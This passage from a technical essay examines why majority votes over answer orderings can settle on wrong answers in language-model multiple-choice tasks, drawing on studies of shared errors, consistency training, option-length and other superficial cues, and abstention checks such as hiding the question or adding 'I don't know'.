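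Asking a second model doesn't reliably catch the errors that remain. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Ding estimated that about five such matches would occur by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. The overlap with Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, while that with Claude Opus 4.7 was smaller and could be due to chance.

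Some of these shared errors may be faults in the test. On one question, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models answered D where the key lists B. All four models may have picked up the same misconception from similar training data, or the key may be wrong, and their agreement isn't enough to tell which.

### How combining orderings settles on a wrong answer

Combining orderings can also create repeated errors. Ok and colleagues combined each ordering with its reversal. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, averaged over their models and all benchmarks with at least three options, but the share of stable-wrong questions also rose, by 6.2 points.

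Both figures come mostly from the same questions, about 16% of the total, on which the answer had previously changed with the order but no longer did. About three fifths of these settled on the right option and two fifths on a wrong one. Accuracy rose only modestly because the model had already been right under some orderings on many of the questions that settled correctly. On some of the questions that settled on a wrong option, it lost right answers that it had occasionally given.

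For nine in ten of the newly stable-wrong questions, the method settled on a wrong option that the model had already chosen more often than any other across the rotations and their reversals. On about two in five of these questions, the model had been wrong under every rotation but had switched between different wrong options. Combining the orderings did not reduce accuracy there, but it hid the changes in answer that could have signalled an error.

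A developer can keep that sign by calculating agreement from the single-ordering answers before combining them. Ok and colleagues point out that a majority vote over a fixed set of orderings has a flip rate of zero by construction, provided that its tie-break ignores position. A flip rate of zero after voting is therefore not evidence of accuracy, and it can't replace agreement between the single-ordering answers.

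The errors that combining created would be easier to spot from the probabilities than the ones that were there already. In the original ordering, the probabilities of the two leading options were 0.42 apart on average for the newly stable-wrong questions, compared with 0.60 for questions that were stable-wrong from the start.

A vote magnifies a wrong lead exactly as it magnifies a right one. Suppose that two options share all the answers to a question, and that each answer is an independent random draw. The table gives the chance that a majority vote is right:

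| Chance that one answer is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% | 15.4% |

Answers from different orderings aren't independent draws, but averaging over orderings still raised accuracy for 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset in tests by Guda and colleagues. The exception was Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, whose accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 55.2% to 45.5%. The study gives conflicting figures for Phi-2 elsewhere, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

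### When wrong answers coincide

A wrong plurality is more likely when a model's errors fall on the same option. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this by taking two wrong answers to the same question at random and calculating the chance that they match. The study used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, and sampled each question eight times in a single order:

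| Test | Model | Match without reasoning | Match with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 77.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | Qwen3-32B | 60.9% | 74.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | Qwen3-8B | 60.1% | 74.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 77.1% |

Reasoning also increased the match on three mathematics tests, for both models. This could be partly because a model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and those questions are harder. To check this, Althoubi compared the two modes only on questions where both made at least two errors. The match was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

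This doesn't make voting worse overall for reasoning models, because they have fewer questions on which a vote could go wrong. Averaged over the tests, the share of questions with less than half of the samples right was 36.9% without reasoning and 13.6% with it. But on the remaining errors, the level of agreement between samples gives a weaker warning. The options stayed in one order throughout, so some of these matching errors might no longer match if the options were shuffled.

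Althoubi also cites a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers using semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. The AUROC was 0.88 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when all the samples gave the same wrong answer. A figure below 0.5 is plausible because right answers vary a little between samples, while these wrong ones didn't vary at all.

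### Evidence from medical questions

Real tasks contain a mixture of varied and repeated errors, and the mixture differs from task to task. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, tested seven models whose weights anyone can download, and registered their plan in advance. They asked each question ten times without changing the order of anything, and used the entropy of the ten answers to predict which answers were wrong. They then withheld the half of the answers with the most disagreement:

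| Dataset | AUROC | Gain in accuracy on the answered half, points | Self-agreement when right | Self-agreement when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 0.73 | 10.2 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| BioASQ | 0.69 | 10.3 | – | – |
| PubMedQA | 0.58 | 4.9 | – | – |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 0.56 | 4.3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The study's summary gives self-agreement figures for two of the datasets, and they show why the results differ so much. On LongHealth, the models repeated their right answers much more consistently than their wrong ones. On MIMIC-IV-ED, which asks where emergency patients should go next, they repeated wrong answers almost as consistently as right ones, so disagreement between orders was little help in telling them apart.

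Abstention still beat withholding answers at random on all four datasets. It also made far better use of the ten samples than voting, which changed accuracy by only 0.15 points. But a gain of 4.3 points is small for a system that leaves half of its questions unanswered. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that disagreement can help sort answers for review but can't certify that an answer is correct.

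The study resampled answers to the same prompt ten times, and shuffling the options might have exposed some errors that this didn't. Errors that come from content would remain, and the study can't show what share of all errors they make up. A developer can estimate that share from labelled questions by counting the wrong answers that the model repeats in every ordering.

### Training a model to give the same answer

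Training can also make answers more consistent, but whether accuracy rises too depends on what the training rewards. Guda and colleagues' fine-tuning method rewards consistency and confidence whether or not the answer is correct. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small set of added weights.

The results for Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, show how differently this can turn out. The first two columns of figures give the share of questions whose answer changed when the options were reversed, and all figures are in per cent:

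| Dataset | Changed, before | Changed, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Accuracy of averaging, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC (school science, 8 options) | 65.4 | 12.6 | 48.9 | 95.1 | 83.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.7 | 13.7 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| TeleQnA (telecommunications) | 55.7 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 38.3 | 51.6 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 81.3 | 21.2 | 37.0 | 32.1 | 38.4 |

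On QASC, the prompt includes facts that help to answer the question. Averaging over orderings raised the untrained model's accuracy from 48.9% to 83.7%, so many of its errors had come from the order of the options. Training for consistency removed that source of error. On MedMCQA, averaging brought the untrained model to only 38.4%. It gave the most support to a wrong option on most questions, so training for consistency had few correct answers to reinforce.

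After training, the model gave the same answer in both orders on 78.8% of MedMCQA questions. It can have been right in both orders on at most 32.1%, so it gave the same wrong answer twice on at least 46.7%. Before training, that share was at most 18.7%, because the model gave the same answer in both orders on only 18.7% of questions. A system that used the trained model and answered only when the two orders agreed would be right on at most 41% of the questions it answered.

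Permutation-aware GRPO, the training method in the 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues, does use the correct answers. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. In the permutation-aware version, the group covers five orderings of the question, the four rotations and one reversal. Each answer gets one reward for being correct and another for matching the content that the group chose most often, right or wrong:

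| Answer | For correctness | For agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the group's most frequent | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Right, but not the most frequent | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, but the most frequent | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong, and not the most frequent | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the group has a tie for first place, every answer gets −1 for agreement. The method also adds small rewards for length and format.

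When most of the group is wrong, a right answer scores no better than the popular wrong one, so training doesn't favor it. Doubling the weight on agreement would give the popular wrong answer a score of +1 and the right one −1. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the three multiple-choice tests was 0.6 to 1.5 points lower than with the standard weight. When every answer in the group is the same wrong one, all the main rewards are equal and the model learns almost nothing from the question, so the method can't easily repair errors that are already stable.

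Accuracy still rose substantially. These are the results on GPQA, in per cent, over all 24 orderings of each question:

| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Agreement, before | Agreement, after | Vote accuracy, before | Vote accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3 | 32.1 | 40.0 | 57.2 | 27.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 42.3 | 48.2 | 72.4 | 30.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.4 | 54.1 | 59.9 | 75.1 | 46.7 | 61.2 |

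Most of the improvement seems to come from the reward for correct answers. Ordinary GRPO, which has no reward for agreement, brought Qwen3-32B to 53.2% accuracy and 74.3% agreement. When Zheng and colleagues added only the agreement reward to ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 0.4 points on GPQA and fell by 1.2 on ARC-Challenge. The full method also compares each answer with the average over all five orderings, and did better than either part alone on most tests.

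For Qwen3-8B, the averages show that wrong answers also became more consistent. After training, its vote was right on 56.7% of questions, but only 42.3% of its single answers were right. Agreement behind the right winners therefore averaged at most 75% (42.3 ÷ 56.7). For overall agreement to reach 72.4%, agreement behind the wrong winners must have averaged at least 70%. Before training, that average was at most 58%, even if every right winner had only the minimum of 6 votes out of 24. After training, average agreement was at most about five points higher for right winners than for wrong ones, which gives an abstention rule little basis for telling them apart.

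Training on shuffled examples has a similar risk, even when every example comes with the correct answer. Chu, Wang and colleagues (*Towards Order Fairness*, 2026) studied the order of documents and worked examples in a prompt, not of answer options. They fine-tuned three small models on five datasets, using either one ordering of each training question or eight shuffled copies. Training on the copies usually made answers more consistent, but accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For each question, they also measured the largest share of orderings that gave the same wrong answer. Averaged over all questions, this share rose in all 15 comparisons.

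The worst case was Qwen-2.5-3B on a set of Chinese mathematics problems. Its consistency rose from 78.0% to 83.2%, while its accuracy fell from 28.3% to 18.8%. Chu and colleagues think the models became consistent by settling on wrong answers. Overfitting could be part of the reason, since the eight copies repeat the same 2,000 questions.

Their own method, a form of reinforcement learning, scores each question by the share of its orderings that the model answers correctly, so a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times scores zero. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 comparisons, and consistency was higher in 14. The average share of orderings behind a repeated wrong answer was lower in 14, usually by less than two points. The gains are small, but they suggest that training can make a model more consistent without making its errors more consistent, as long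 as the reward for consistency depends on being right.

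## Questions that can be answered from superficial cues

Exam-takers who don't know an answer can often beat chance by picking the longest option or the one that doesn't fit with the rest. Language models can do this too. A *superficial cue* is a feature of the question or options that lets someone predict the answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. Most cues are in an option's text, so shuffling the options doesn't remove a model's preference for them.

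| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Greater length or detail | One option is a full sentence and the others are two words each |
| Words shared with the question | The question mentions a membrane, and so does one option |
| Hedged or negative phrasing | One option contains "usually" or opens with "No" |
| Odd one out | Three options are kitchen items and the fourth is a car engine |
| Near-duplicates | Two options mean the same, so neither can be the only right answer |

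Take an invented question about what the spleen mainly does. The right option is "filters blood". Two wrong options are just as short ("makes bile" and "stores urine"), and the third is "produces the enzymes that break down fats and proteins in the small intestine". Suppose a model knows nothing about the spleen but has a sevenfold preference for the most detailed option. That option then has a support of 7 ÷ (7 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.70, and each of the others has 0.10. With letter preferences of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the result depends on the letter as follows:

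| Letter of the detailed option | Its support × preference | Highest product of a rival | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.875 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.636 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.636 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.438 |

The wrong option wins even in position D, so it would win all 24 orderings, with an agreement of 1 and a mean probability of 0.646. In the earlier invented question, the right option won with an agreement of 0.5 and a mean probability of 0.385. A system that used either score to decide when to abstain would withhold that right answer before this wrong one.

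A little knowledge may not correct the error. Suppose that, without the effect of length, the model would give "filters blood" three times the probability of each other option. The detailed option would still have more than twice the support of "filters blood" (0.58 against 0.25). It would lose the rotation that puts it at D and "filters blood" at A, but win the other three. Agreement would fall to 0.75, and the vote would still be wrong.

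### Changing the length of an option

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, measured the effect of length with the question in view. They had GPT-4o write longer versions of the options without adding helpful information, then used the longer version of either the right option or one wrong option. Accuracy on MMLU, in per cent:

| Model | Original options | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
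|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

GPT-4o saw the correct answers while rewriting the questions, so it could have added hints by accident. Human checkers found a problem in only one of 100 rewritten questions, so hints are unlikely to explain changes this large. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4o than for the smallest model. All these models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first, so these results are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

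When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all the wrong options, the models tended to choose the right one, which was now the only short option. A fixed preference for long options therefore doesn't fully describe the models' behavior. They may respond to how an option differs from the others. If so, the strength of each cue depends on the whole list, but shuffling the list still doesn't remove the cue.

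Models that answer questions about images show a similar bias. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that the length of the options often outweighed the visual evidence when the options were hard to tell apart. In one 7-billion-parameter model, a preference for long wrong options appeared in the middle layers, well before the model settled on an answer. This suggests that the preference affects how the model evaluates the options, not only how it writes its answer.

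### Answering without the question

The standard way to look for cues is to hide the question and see whether a model can still choose the right option. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) did this with four open models, now obsolete, on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations. The prompts included solved examples with their questions also hidden. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which were right.

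Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations:

- Memorisation: They showed the question with the right answer in all four places, with blank options or with no options at all. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and accuracy was barely above the baseline in one case and no better in the others. A model that had memorised the answer's text could have escaped this test.
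- Cues in single options: The models judged each option alone as true or false. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than seeing all the options together, so the models were probably also comparing them.
- Guessing the question: The models first wrote a question that would fit the options, then answered it. In 43 cases on ARC, Llama 2 picked the right option this way and its question was answerable. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the hidden one.

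Newer models can answer some professional exam questions from the options alone. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options from 11,990 questions in the Ukrainian judges' exam, each under eight random orderings. It was right 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It chose the right option all eight times on 1,419 questions (11.8%), where guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one. A model can therefore reach full agreement on the right answer without seeing the question.

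Haiku also got more questions wrong every time than pure guessing would produce (29.3%, compared with about 10%). On many of these questions, something about the wrong options probably led the model to choose them, though not necessarily the same one each time.

Length explains little of this, since always choosing the option with the most words scored only 30.1%. Searching Ukrainian legislation for the options' exact wording did worse than guessing. Ovcharov concludes that the model recognises which option sounds most like real law. A Swiss law benchmark, LEXam, showed no such effect because its options are references such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question.

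### The case of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, shows how hard it is to remove superficial cues. Its first multiple-choice version paired one true answer with several false ones, many of them paraphrases of each other because the list was originally used to grade free-text answers. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turner and Kurzeja exploited this in 2025. A small classifier that was not given the questions came close to the best models' accuracy by ruling out paraphrases and picking the odd one out.

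The benchmark's creators responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They argue that models had probably not been using these tricks. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all scored higher on the new one. This is weak evidence, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right on the new version and only about a 22% chance on the old one.

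The new version has its own superficial cues. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer's wording, including its length, negations and hedges, and it distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. Negation is partly a legitimate cue, since "no" is often the right response to a misconception, but a model that has learned to favour "no" would get the same credit as one that knows the facts.

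Namjoo and colleagues found that answer length was an even stronger cue in HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and made-up answers. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The six features alone reached an AUROC of 0.973.

### Whether models need the cues when they see the question

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) argues that a model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be using legitimate inference rather than superficial cues. It might discard a false statement, recall a relevant fact or work out what the question must have been, as students with partial knowledge do.

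Twelve models answered 1,000 multiple-choice items from each of three benchmarks, both with the question and with only the answer options. All 12 beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC this way. Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 comparisons with the question and in 15 of 36 without it.

The researchers then classified the strategies in 180 written chains of reasoning. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more of them used facts or reconstructed the question. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers. When a model tried to guess the ARC question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones. Written reasoning may not show how a model chose its answer, though the reasoning in this study passed three standard checks of whether it does.

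If a model can answer correctly with the question hidden, the options contain enough information to find the answer, but the model may not rely on this information when it can read the question. Experiments that change a cue while the question stays visible are better evidence of whether it does. Zhao and colleagues' length test is one such experiment, and it shows that at least some models rely on cues.

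Even a legitimate inference from the answer options can produce a confident error if the options suggest a different question from the one asked. Someone who sees three mammals and a lizard would probably guess that the question asks for the reptile. If it asks which animal lays eggs and one of the mammals is a platypus, there are two right answers, and a model that has settled on the lizard will miss the platypus.

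### Why a cutoff fails when the cues change

An abstention cutoff that looks safe on labelled questions can fail if the cues point to the right answer there but not in real use. The previous invented example had 500 labelled questions, with 300 unanimous answers and 24 errors among them. Suppose the model knew 200 of the 300 answers and chose the longest option on the other 100. If the longest option was right on 76 of those, the total is 276 right and 24 wrong, as before. The table shows what happens if the cue changes but the model's knowledge doesn't:

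| Longest option on the 100 unknown questions | Unanimous answers | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 76, as in the labelled set | 300 | 276 | 8.0% |
| Right on 25, no better than chance | 300 | 225 | 25.0% |
| Never right | 300 | 200 | 33.3% |

Coverage stays at 60% in every row, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem. Such a change is plausible, because exam writers often make the right option longer so that it is precise, but there is no reason to expect the right option in a list of complaint categories to be longer.

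Namjoo and colleagues ran a comparable experiment. They trained classifiers to recognise true answers in TruthfulQA, using the internal states of nine language models. They then tested them on two new sets of 131 questions, each with one true and one false answer. One set had natural wording. In the other, the false answers had the length, hedges and negations typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. The last column is for classifiers trained on a subset of 476 questions with most of the cues removed. Accuracy is in per cent, and guessing would give 50:

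| Classifier based on | Natural wording | Cues reversed | Cues reversed, cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six wording features | 59.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.4 | 26.7 | 45.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1 | 43.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4 | 58.8 | 63.4 |

Complete reversal is an extreme case, and these results come from trained classifiers, not models answering questions. Still, they show that a rule fitted to questions with strong cues can do worse than guessing on other questions. Cleaning the data significantly helped five of the nine classifiers.

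A developer can look for this risk in the labelled questions without extra model calls. One way is to compare the error rate of unanimous answers where the longest option won with the error rate where it didn't. If unanimous answers are much more accurate when the longest option wins, the cutoff may depend on length. This gap is a reason to run the checks below, but it isn't proof, because it could also arise if the longest option is right more often.

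### Checks that change more than the order

The easiest check is to remove the question, which needs no labels or rewriting and makes the prompts shorter. The check should use several answer orders, because with only one, a model's preference for a letter can look like a response to a cue. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% in Ovcharov's test without recognising anything, because it nearly always answered A and A was correct more often than the other letters. The check also can't detect cues that come from words an option shares with the question.

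This check should use the same model that will answer the real questions. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku could answer from the options alone in at least five of eight attempts. On the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%.

Equalising the lengths of the options tests only the length cue, and the model still sees the question. It requires rewriting the options, checking that their meaning is unchanged and collecting another round of votes. A more thorough version would lengthen each option in turn, which should cancel a fixed preference for longer or shorter options much as rotation cancels a preference for a letter. That would multiply the number of calls by the number of options, and none of these studies tried it.

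Replacing the wrong options can remove several cues at once, including an odd one out. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe a question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was still the right answer, the model chose the bottle. They changed the right option, but changing the wrong ones could also have removed the odd one out.

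New options can also make a question harder or add different cues, so a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues used a database of medical facts to write misleading wrong options for six medical benchmarks. DeepSeek V3's average accuracy fell from 67.0% to 56.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 71.5% to 61.2%. But on the hardest benchmark, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 30.1%. When Ovcharov rewrote wrong options, accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, which is below chance, so the new wrong options looked more correct than the right ones. The check also requires knowing the right answer, and ideally an expert would confirm that no new option is also right.

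Paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on particular words. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing benchmark questions significantly lowered the scores of 34 models. Testing whether a model relies on a word shared by the question and an option requires paraphrasing the options or replacing that word in the question. This takes about as much work as equalising lengths.

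### Removing the right option or adding "I don't know"

If the right option is missing, a model that knows the answer should reject the list. Guo and colleagues tested 17 models on three medical benchmarks, replacing the right option with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On complex cases from a medical journal, with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time when it was offered, compared with 25% for "I don't know" and 20% for "I need assistance". Abstaining was always the right response, but how often the model did so depended heavily on the option's wording. A wrong choice may therefore reflect reluctance to abstain rather than reliance on a superficial cue.

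The test needs labelled questions, because someone has to know which option to remove. For unlabelled questions, one could remove the option that won the vote and add "none of the above". If the model then chose another listed option, its original choice might have been only a relative preference. This variant is untested and would have the same problem with wording.

Models rarely choose "I don't know" when it is offered beside the usual options, though offering it seems a simpler way to let them abstain. Guo and colleagues removed the right answer and offered both "None of the Above" and "I don't know". On average, the models chose "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and a wrong option in 52% to 71%. For some models, adding "I don't know" increased the share of wrong choices.

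Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, use the same option differently. They ask the question normally, then ask again with "I don't know" inserted at a random place. If the answer changes in any way, the system abstains. They tested four small models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, 1,600 answers in all:

| First answer | Same answer again | Another listed option | "I don't know" |
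|---|---|---|---|
| Right (956) | 807 | 138 | 11 |
| Wrong (644) | 322 | 301 | 21 |

The models chose "I don't know" only 32 times, so nearly all the abstentions came from switching between ordinary options. The system answered 71% of the questions and got 71% of those right, compared with 60% when it answered every question. It still gave half of the wrong answers it had given without abstaining.

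This is a useful gain for one extra call, but some of it may come from order, because inserting an option moves every later option down one place and changes its letter. Putting "I don't know" last would keep the other letters the same and show how much the new option itself contributes. The study also didn't compare the method with asking twice under different orderings. Neither adding an option nor reordering removes a cue from the original options, so the model would probably still give the wrong answer about the spleen in both cases.

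### Asking for an answer in the model's own words

A model that answers in free text, without seeing the options, can't use cues in them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for benchmarks, with a second model comparing each answer with a reference answer. The rankings of several models changed significantly under this method, which also agreed better with human grading than multiple choice did. In a voting system, the second model would instead match the free-text answer to one of the options.

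Some questions don't work without their options, such as "Which of these is the most likely cause?" In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) could convert only about 3,000 of 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams to a form without options. Matching the model's answer to an option afterwards adds errors of its own, though people agreed with 95.5% of the matches in a sample of 300. Hanna and Feng's results showed that answering first and matching later can also lower accuracy, so this method may be better as a check than as a replacement for the vote.

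ReMedQA combines several of these checks. Each question appears in seven versions, including a free-text one, one that replaces the right option with "None of the provided options" and one that asks for the three wrong options. GPT-5-mini's answers were consistent across all seven on 62.8% of questions and right in all seven on 58.0%. A rule that answered only when all seven agreed would therefore be right on at most 92% of the questions it answered, compared with an average accuracy of 84.4%. Even this strict rule would be little help for a weak model such as MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, which would be right on at most 53% of the questions it answered, compared with an average accuracy of 52.1%.

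Cocchieri and colleagues also hid the questions from three reasoning models, which typically still scored between 40% and 50%. The models' answers were rarely consistent across the different versions, which Cocchieri and colleagues take as a sign that cues are a fragile basis for answers. A vote over orderings might still miss such answers, because only one version changed the order of the options, while the others changed the labels or the task itself. Haiku chose the right answer eight times out of eight on 1,419 questions it was not shown, so choices made without the question can be perfectly stable under shuffling.

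Running every check on every question would cost far more than the vote itself. It makes more sense to run them on a sample of unanimous answers, since a split vote is already a reason for doubt. For those unanimous answers, the results suggest the following:

| Check | Same option wins | Result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the question | The options alone can produce this answer, so agreement is weak evidence of knowledge | The model probably used the question, but may still hold a false belief |
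| Equalise lengths | Length probably didn't decide the answer | Length or detail may have decided it |
| Replace the wrong options | If the answer is right, it didn't depend on the old wrong options | The old options may have contained cues, or the new ones may be harder |
| Paraphrase | The exact wording probably didn't matter | The answer depends on wording, so agreement overstates confidence |
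| Remove the right option | If the vote was wrong, the same error persists | If the vote was right, choosing "none" supports it, while choosing a wrong option suggests guessing or reluctance to abstain |
| Add "I don't know" | Slightly reassuring, since half of the wrong answers also survived | A reason to abstain, even if the model switched to another ordinary option |
| Ask for free text | Cues in the options can't explain the answer, but a false belief can | The options may have influenced the vote, or the matching may have failed |
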